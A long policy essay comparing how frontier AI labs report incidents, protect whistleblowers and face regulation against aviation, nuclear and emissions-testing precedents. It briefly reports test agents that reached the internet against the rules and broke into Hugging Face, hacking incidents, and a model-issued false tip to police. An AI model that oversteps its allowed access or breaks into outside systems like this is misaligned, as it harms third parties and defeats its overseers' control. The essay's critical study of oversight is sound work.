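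When a lab files a report, few people will see it. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts reports from public records requests. The state can share them with lawmakers and other agencies, but those copies may omit what a company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary with anonymous, combined figures. Secrecy can encourage frankness, as at INPO, but INPO's members hear one another's grades, while safety engineers at other labs can learn very little from a yearly total.

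### Where a near miss can go

No law requires a lab to report a near miss. California's official channel, set up under SB 53, is for critical safety incidents and summaries of risk assessments. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, and the law gives some protection to employees who raise serious dangers. Neither route suits an engineer who has noticed something odd in a test and wants other labs to know.

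Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, have had an agreement since 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it privately, so outsiders cannot judge how well the agreement works. The events of July are not encouraging, because OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet against the rules in May, yet Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement.

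Volunteers and researchers have built up the AI Incident Database since 2020, and the OECD runs a similar collection. Both are public but rely heavily on news stories, so they miss incidents that journalists haven't heard about. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has accepted confidential reports of AI incidents since 2024 and shares them in anonymous form. This is the closest equivalent to ASRS, but it lacks the waiver that gives pilots a personal reason to report.

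The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants each lab to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones to try to determine what drove the behaviour and how it arose in training. A shared log would also help with the problem OpenAI had in June, since staff can recognise a pattern more easily when they can compare earlier cases.

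### The cases by aviation's standards

When aviation's arrangements for reporting and investigating incidents work, they give early warning to others who face the same hazard, protect the person who reports it, assign the investigation to someone independent, and turn the lesson into a rule.

| Case | Early warning shared | Reporter protected | Investigator independent | Lesson made binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
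| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No; the warnings did not even reach the right people inside OpenAI | Unclear, though OpenAI's report blames no individual | Partly; outsiders worked within OpenAI's limits | No; OpenAI wrote its own new rules |
| Anthropic's four hacking incidents | Only after OpenAI's announcement prompted a search | Unclear | Partly; Anthropic agreed to an eight-week METR investigation with wide access | No; Anthropic chose its own remedies |
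| False tip to Philadelphia police | No; the police waited 81 days | Unclear | No; Anthropic reported on itself | No; Anthropic can restore internet access when it likes |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Yes; AISI published a report | Largely; AISI does not work for Anthropic | Partly; AISI had set up the test itself | No; AISI changed only its own practice |

The labs come closest to aviation's standard on investigation, and they have improved quickly. Anthropic's agreement with METR came within weeks of OpenAI's and allowed more time. Protection for people who report incidents is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. In its report, OpenAI describes gaps in process and does not blame the on-call staff who let the test continue, which is how a just culture should treat an honest misjudgement. But a published report cannot show how managers treated those staff, or whether the next engineer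 who sees something strange will feel able to stop an expensive test.

None of these AI incidents has led to a rule that every lab must follow. By contrast, the FAA's new landing procedures after the Air Canada near miss applied to every airline that used San Francisco. OpenAI cut back internet access from its research tests in July, AISI stopped allowing it as standard, and Anthropic suspended it in October. Each acted after a model in one of its own tests had reached real systems, and no regulator has told the other labs to do the same.

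## Who is held to account when a lab's safety work fails?

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit whose staff took part in the outside inquiry. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to the break-in, but they may still make safety staff at every lab wary of working closely with outsiders.

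### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

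Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The table combines that letter with what each of them said publicly.

| Name | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring of models' written reasoning; contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies as the investigation went on |
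| Balesni | Commitments between companies to keep models possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Written arguments that models are safe | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported the mistake within minutes |

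OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, another of the outside investigators. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter by twenty House Democrats that contains this claim. If it is right, OpenAI had some reason for concern, because a lab has secrets worth protecting and deleted messages can't be checked to see whether a conversation was harmless. But using disappearing messages does not prove that anyone leaked anything, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider decide.

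Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. OpenAI could test it by comparing anonymous staff surveys, or the number of concerns raised internally, from before and after October.

OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. An airline with an Aviation Safety Action Program could not have decided a comparable case about a safety report on its own, because employees and the FAA also have a say in whether the reporter is protected. The researchers' most practical request is that OpenAI state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Without such a rule, a cautious employee will say as little as possible to an outside evaluator, whatever access the company has promised.

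OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Two such episodes make it harder for staff to tell whether someone was dismissed for leaking or for speaking up. They do not establish that OpenAI punishes dissent, because any large company will sometimes dismiss people for leaking.

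Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates their control, since Hugging Face and Reuters each revealed an incident before OpenAI did. But outsiders can reveal only the incidents they learn about, so the public depends on a lab's staff to disclose failures that stay inside it.

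### What the law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, is the main American law written to protect these employees. It forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", meaning one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition excludes contractors, as well as engineers who train models and happen to notice something alarming. It is unclear whether the on-call staff who followed up OpenAI's alert in June would qualify.

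A covered employee may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is either a violation of SB 53 itself or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers as eligible recipients.

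Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's legal guide, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and give its officers and directors a quarterly summary. This is a good rule because it prohibits the silence typical of the bureaucratic level of the maturity ladder and makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

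An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees, according to a summary by the California Legislature.

The three people OpenAI dismissed probably held jobs that SB 53 covers. But METR and Greenblatt are not among the law's protected recipients, so a claim under SB 53 would have to rest on concerns the three raised inside the company or with the authorities. Those concerns would also have to involve a specific danger, and a worry that models are gradually becoming harder to monitor might not count. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report suspected breaches of the law. A lab can therefore promise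 an evaluator free access to the company while the staff who talk to that evaluator have little legal protection.

The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, 24 days before Newsom signed it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also criticises the law, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring employers to post notices of workers' rights. "Illusion" is about right for a contractor, but too strong for a safety researcher who writes to the attorney general about an imminent danger.

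The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees in every state. It would cover reports of lawbreaking and of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

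### Who answers at the top

Citing the *New York Times*, the House Democrats also say in their letter that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers add that OpenAI left these warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter.

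SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance, but not to name anyone with the powers of an airline's accountable executive. The nearest equivalent at the five labs is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. This gave the officer real responsibility, but Anthropic created the post and can abolish it, whereas federal law requires an airline to fill the equivalent post.

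OpenAI has recently made responsibility harder to trace. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public database of incidents, reports that the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, in August and gave its duties to other groups. Spreading such work can be justified, since an airline also wants every manager to manage safety, but the airline still keeps one person who is accountable for all of it.

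Executives answer to boards, and two labs have unusual ones. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI and can appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, one of the recipients of the three researchers' letter, can order the company to halt a release. That power was part of the terms on which the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, so it has more weight than a company policy.

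On paper, the committee resembles a drug factory's quality unit. The main difference is that a factory cannot ship a batch until the quality unit approves it, whereas the committee has to decide to step in. The committee's members are also part-time directors who depend on managers for most of what they know, while a quality unit sees the records itself.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors and remove those it has chosen. Its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, so they do not profit from a hurried launch. The trust cannot stop a release itself, but it could replace directors who refused to stop one. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

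Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to listed companies whose founders hold most of the votes. Their boards can question a launch, but founders who disagree can replace the directors.

Directors face some legal risk. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, so their boards have the same duty to oversee. It requires them to have a way of hearing about serious dangers and to respond to what they hear, but not to choose the safest course.

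### What California can do

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to publish a safety framework, failing to report a critical safety incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own framework. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives labs a reason to keep those promises vague. A lab that says only that it "may" pause development doesn't violate its framework by continuing.

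The maximum fine for one violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.003%, or 18 minutes of revenue, for a company with revenue of $30 billion. The publicity would harm the company more than the fine, as it does when the FDA publishes a warning letter. New York's RAISE Act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

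SB 53's limits are deliberate: California legislative staff who analysed it called it "much narrower" than the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and described its approach as very light-touch, relying on transparency to ensure safety. The summer's incidents changed Newsom's mind, at least in part. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his September order revived parts of the vetoed bill.

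On 18 November, the governor's office announced the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. Companies would need a verified way to shut a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

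These powers would bring California's oversight much closer to that of an aviation regulator than SB 53 does. But Newsom leaves office in early January 2027, about seven weeks after the announcement, so the legislature would have to pass them and his successor sign them. Two related measures are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The register could reduce the labs' control over who counts as a qualified assessor, but it does not give assessors the power to stop a release.

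### Brussels has powers, Washington has a pledge

The European Union has the strongest existing law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, the Commission can require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum is $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum for one violation.

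OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's full voluntary code of practice, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. One measure in that chapter asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its suggested signs of one include leaders who set an example, staff who can challenge decisions, internal reporting channels that people use, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to addressing safety culture directly, and it would give European officials a reason to ask OpenAI how its staff answered such surveys after October.

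The US government has so far relied on a pledge. In late September 2026 the labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose four commitments include the one on outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company two days before it dismissed the three researchers. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue from this sequence that a voluntary regime lets each company share what it likes and hide the rest. All three advocate for whistleblowers and assume the worst about OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. Their point about enforcement holds even if those reasons were good, because the accord gives nobody the authority to check.

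Congress has three proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They differ in how much a company would have to prove:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as the FAA must approve an airliner's design.
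- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Airlines had about twice as long to comply with the FAA's rule on safety management systems, but a lab that released a model every four months would still release four before the Act's measures took effect.

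### What a court could do

Someone who suffers harm can sue an AI company for negligence under existing law. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that negligence law gives legal force to standards that look voluntary. American courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, and following the industry's custom is not a complete defence. In 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because their boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Most other tugs had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

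The same reasoning could apply to a lab. Suppose monitoring software costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $5 million in losses each year, so a court might find that a lab acted unreasonably by going without it, even if no other lab had bought it.

Kierans and colleagues apply the argument to plans for halting development, which voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests developers have. They conclude that a company without such a plan is already breaching its duty of care, and that many labs appeared to lack one. Their description of the labs is now out of date, since METR found halting rules at four of the five largest by December 2025. Their legal conclusion is untested. A defendant would certainly quote NIST's advice that companies use its framework as best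 suits their needs. A claimant could quote the California Legislature, which wrote into SB 53 that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Even if a court found a breach, the injured person would still have to show that the missing plan led to the harm.

Proving what caused the harm may be the hardest step. Kierans and colleagues point to medicine, where courts struggle to tell whether a doctor's error or a faulty AI system injured a patient, even though the doctor was supervising the system. The lab holds the evidence about a frontier model. A proposed European directive on AI liability would have given claimants a right to some of this evidence for high-risk systems, but the EU dropped the proposal in 2025.

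The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped American nuclear operators' liability for an accident while ensuring that money was available to pay victims quickly. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a similar cap if they obtain federal certification and document their safety decisions. The cap would give labs a financial reason to accept inspection, but the public would bear the cost of any damage above it. The public would probably bear much of that cost even without a cap, since a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company responsible.

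Insurers could press labs to improve safety before an accident, as the nuclear utilities' insurer did with its members. That insurer relied on INPO's ratings, and nobody rates labs' practice in a comparable way. Until insurers can tell careful labs from careless ones, they can only charge both high premiums or exclude the worst risks.

### Could anyone ground a model?

The day after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft without waiting for the NTSB to find the cause. The table compares the power to ground aircraft and the power to suspend a pilot's licence with the powers that exist or may soon exist for AI.

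| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a release? | Could it remove a responsible person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes, within the EU | No |
| Negligence suit | Law | Rarely, since most suits follow the harm | No |
| OpenAI's safety committee and Foundation | Company governance, under terms agreed with two states | Yes | Yes; the Foundation can remove directors |
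| Anthropic's trust | Company governance | Only by changing the board | Yes; it can remove the directors it chose |
| White House accord | Pledge | No | No |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | Yes, in an emergency | None announced |
| Three federal bills | Proposal | Yes | Unclear |

The Commission's power under the AI Act is the closest existing equivalent to a grounding order, but it would probably work more slowly because officials would normally need to gather evidence and hear from the company first. The FAA could act within a day partly because it had certified the aircraft and already knew the design. A regulator that first studies a model after something has gone wrong will either delay its decision or act without understanding the model well.

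Nobody needs a licence to run a frontier lab's safety work, so no mechanism outside the companies can bar anyone from doing it. An executive who leaves one lab over a safety failure can immediately start at another, while a pilot who loses a licence cannot fly for a rival airline.

Control over releases would not be enough either. Nearly all the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. By late October, according to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was voluntary, so the lawmakers could only ask OpenAI to keep it until independent oversight was in place. To order a pause, an American regulator would need authority over how labs train, test and use models before releasing them.

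## Does competition weaken safety?

Studies of older industries give mixed evidence on whether competition weakens safety. Competition did no visible harm to safety at American nuclear plants, but it led garages in New York to pass cars that should have failed their exhaust tests. OpenAI chose to pause the training of its most capable models, but a lab that stops alone gives its rivals time to pull ahead, so competition could still weaken safety at AI labs.

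### Airlines, reactors and exhaust tests

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and tested whether an airline's profits in one year predicted its accidents in the next. Rose controlled for flight length, each airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over time. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

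This estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. But it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so better managers at some airlines probably don't explain the link. The link was strongest at small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year.

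Rose measured profit, though, and competition is only one thing that reduces it. Congress removed most controls on fares and routes in 1978, which let new airlines in and set off price wars. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards.

Later research by Peter Madsen found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU, his university, he analyzed 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. If this is right, airlines are most at risk when they are just short of the goal or just past it, and a small saving on training or maintenance could decide whether managers reach it.

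From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed with utilities, so that industry-wide improvements would not affect the result. The reactors that changed hands had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers. They also generated more electricity.

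Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed the data on emergency shutdowns, corrected what they saw as methodological errors, and found a much smaller improvement. It was no longer significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply. The safest conclusion is that competition did not make these measures worse and may not have improved them, though nobody could measure its effect on the chance of a meltdown.

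Competition did the most damage in the market for exhaust tests. New York State licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, so garages can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and fleet depots between 2007 and 2010. They counted each site's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks.

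Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this meant roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed got through. Garages had a good reason to be lenient, because a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year.

Two further results make it likely that competition was the cause. Depots that test only their own fleet, such as a city's police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other testers operated nearby. Competition increased leniency more at new garages, which were still looking for customers, than at established ones.

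### Who pays for an accident

The studies reach different results partly because safety failures hurt different people in each industry. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) explains that a reactor in a competitive market earns a large profit whenever it runs, so a safety problem that shuts it down is very expensive for the owner. A garage that passes a car with excessive emissions loses nothing, because the harm falls on everyone who breathes the air.

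The effect of competition on safety also depends on what customers want. Airline passengers want a safe airline, although they cannot inspect its maintenance, but drivers whose cars pollute heavily want a lax emissions test.

| Market | Who bears the cost of poor safety | Do customers want strict checks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The owner for a shutdown; mostly the public for a meltdown | Most electricity buyers have no way to judge | No worse under competition |
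| Airlines | The airline, its passengers and its crew | Yes, but they cannot see the checks | Lower profits went with more accidents, mainly at small airlines |
| Exhaust tests | The public | No | More rivals, more lenient tests |

Hausman says the nuclear result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, since the law limits what an owner has to pay after a catastrophe. The result also might not hold at a plant nearing permanent closure, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

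Competition should make a frontier lab's models more reliable, because a customer may leave if a model deletes their files. In this respect, the lab resembles a reactor owner. But if its model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the lab. Customers gain little from the filters that prevent this, and a biologist with an innocent question may find them a nuisance. For its worst risks, then, a lab is much closer to the garage, and it also tests its own models rather than someone else's.

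Competition can also make outside evaluators more lenient. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that credit ratings became more generous after a third agency entered the market, because companies choose and pay the agencies that rate them. California's new register of AI auditors could have the same effect if labs can choose the most lenient auditor on it.

### Boeing had the right documents

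The risk of an expensive accident may not deter a company. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, yet the decisions behind them came from ordinary competition for customers. In 2011 American Airlines was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus, including the A320neo, a version of Airbus's best-selling model with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, but instead it promised to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design. It also wanted existing 737 pilots to fly the new version, the MAX, without simulator training, and agreed to refund Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they needed that training.

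The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo was among the main causes. They also published a Boeing survey from 2016, two years before the first crash, of employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% had felt undue pressure.

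Competition alone cannot explain the 737 MAX crashes, because Airbus competed for the same customers and its A320neo had no comparable crashes. But the case shows how the incentive to avoid accidents can fail. Boeing stood to lose an order within weeks, while a crash was uncertain and years away.

After the crashes, Boeing voluntarily adopted a safety management system (SMS), well before the FAA's rule required one. Outside experts spent about a year reviewing it, reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents, holding over 250 interviews and visiting six sites. They found a "disconnect" between managers and engineers, and in February 2024 they published 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

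Boeing's written procedures matched the frameworks of ICAO and the FAA. But the experts found that many employees did not understand their part in the system, because the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing. Staff doubted that the reporting channels would protect them. Boeing had reorganised the unit that approves aircraft on the FAA's behalf to give managers less opportunity to interfere, but managers could still punish the unit's staff through their pay or by ranking them high for layoffs.

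On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The seats beside it were empty and nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair some rivets and had put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing required a record of any such removal, but nobody had made one. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that its voluntary safety management system had not identified the risk.

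The FAA later said that, in the same months, a Boeing employee urged a colleague with approval powers to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had decided that the jet did not comply. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports that Boeing has paid a penalty for safety and production violations on the 737. The $3.1 million is less than half an hour of the company's revenue. After the door-plug accident, the FAA also limited Boeing's production and its right to approve its own aircraft, which must have cost the company far more.

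Boeing has since won back much of the FAA's trust. From late July, the company could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 jets (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026). The decision followed an eight-month review of production and quality (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026) and came seven years and nine months after the first 737 MAX crash. Boeing's chief executive is cautious about raising production to 52 aircraft per month (CAPA, *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*).

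*Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line. The transport department's inspector general is also examining how well the FAA oversees Boeing and other manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, from the German trade site airliners.de. Restored powers and rising output show that the regulator is more confident, but they do not yet show whether a Boeing engineer can refuse to sign without worrying about the next round of layoffs.

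### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition was bound to make one promise in Anthropic's original safety policy harder to keep. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, summarized it as a promise to stop building models if the company could no longer control them. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow or stop development unilaterally. *Time* reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

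When several labs are about equally advanced, each can reasonably believe it is not the clear leader, so none has to wait.

The old promise was not absolute, however. An earlier version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

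OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework has much the same effect, because its safeguards depend on whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe, and Meta's model no longer does so once a rival's model offers the same help.

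Each clause is sensible for a single lab. If a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere, a lab that withholds it loses customers and protects few people. But together the clauses let the least careful lab lower the standard for the rest. OpenAI's threshold for biological danger has a fixed 2021 baseline, but its clause allows the safeguards tied to that threshold to weaken.

*Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about catastrophic risks, describes the result as a vicious cycle. Looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every lab a reason to loosen them further. Anthropic did change its written policy, but nobody has shown that any lab has yet lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. Evidence about practice will come when a lab decides that a model is too risky and a competitor is about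 to release its own.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and then built a company that competes with it. Dario Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". In a public reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argues that by showing how to build AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry". He says such practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

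Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had listed nine things that made Anthropic look like any other company in a race. These included its own chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Calvin also objected to the change in the safety policy and to a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on Anthropic's internal use of its models. He cited Anthropic's remark, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". His last item was a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

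Amodei replied that the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business, and conceded that the company could have handled the remark and the draft bill better. Amodei then offered a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money or goodwill:

- support for SB 53, in a stronger form than the one that passed, when regulation was politically unpopular
- strict filters against biological misuse
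- the delayed release of Mythos
- a clash with the Department of War
- support for limits on chip exports, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- long published reports on its models
- a recent gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

These choices are better evidence than a statement of values, because most of them required Anthropic to give something up. Filters and a delayed release bear directly on safety, but export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company might have supported them even without safety concerns. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices involved substantial sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

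Even a careful company can add to the total danger by taking part. Suppose three labs each have a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fourth, more careful lab joins with a 1% chance. The combined risk rises from about 5.9% to 6.8%. To offset this, the fourth lab has to persuade the other three to cut their risk by about a sixth, from 2% to 1.67% each. If its arrival makes them hurry, the cut has to be larger. These numbers are invented, but the argument over Anthropic depends on whether a careful lab removes more risk through its influence on others than it adds, and nobody has measured either amount.

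There is some evidence that rivals follow when one lab adopts a safety measure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frontier safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's first one. METR's embedded evaluators may become another test of whether rivals follow, since no other lab is known to have given outsiders the same standing access. But the clauses about rivals spread as well. The remark about second place also points to a flaw in the strategy. If only the leader can do safety, every lab has a safety argument for going faster, and all but one will fail to take the lead.

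### Three kinds of critic

The day before Anthropic went public in November, CAIS and a group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to CAIS's own newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

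Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, points out that Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development as Beff Jezos, also signed the statement. Signatories who want AI to stop and those who want it to speed up agree here only about Anthropic, and some run companies that compete with it, so the list of names proves little. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is true, but the claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, since the company published the new policy and newspapers covered it.

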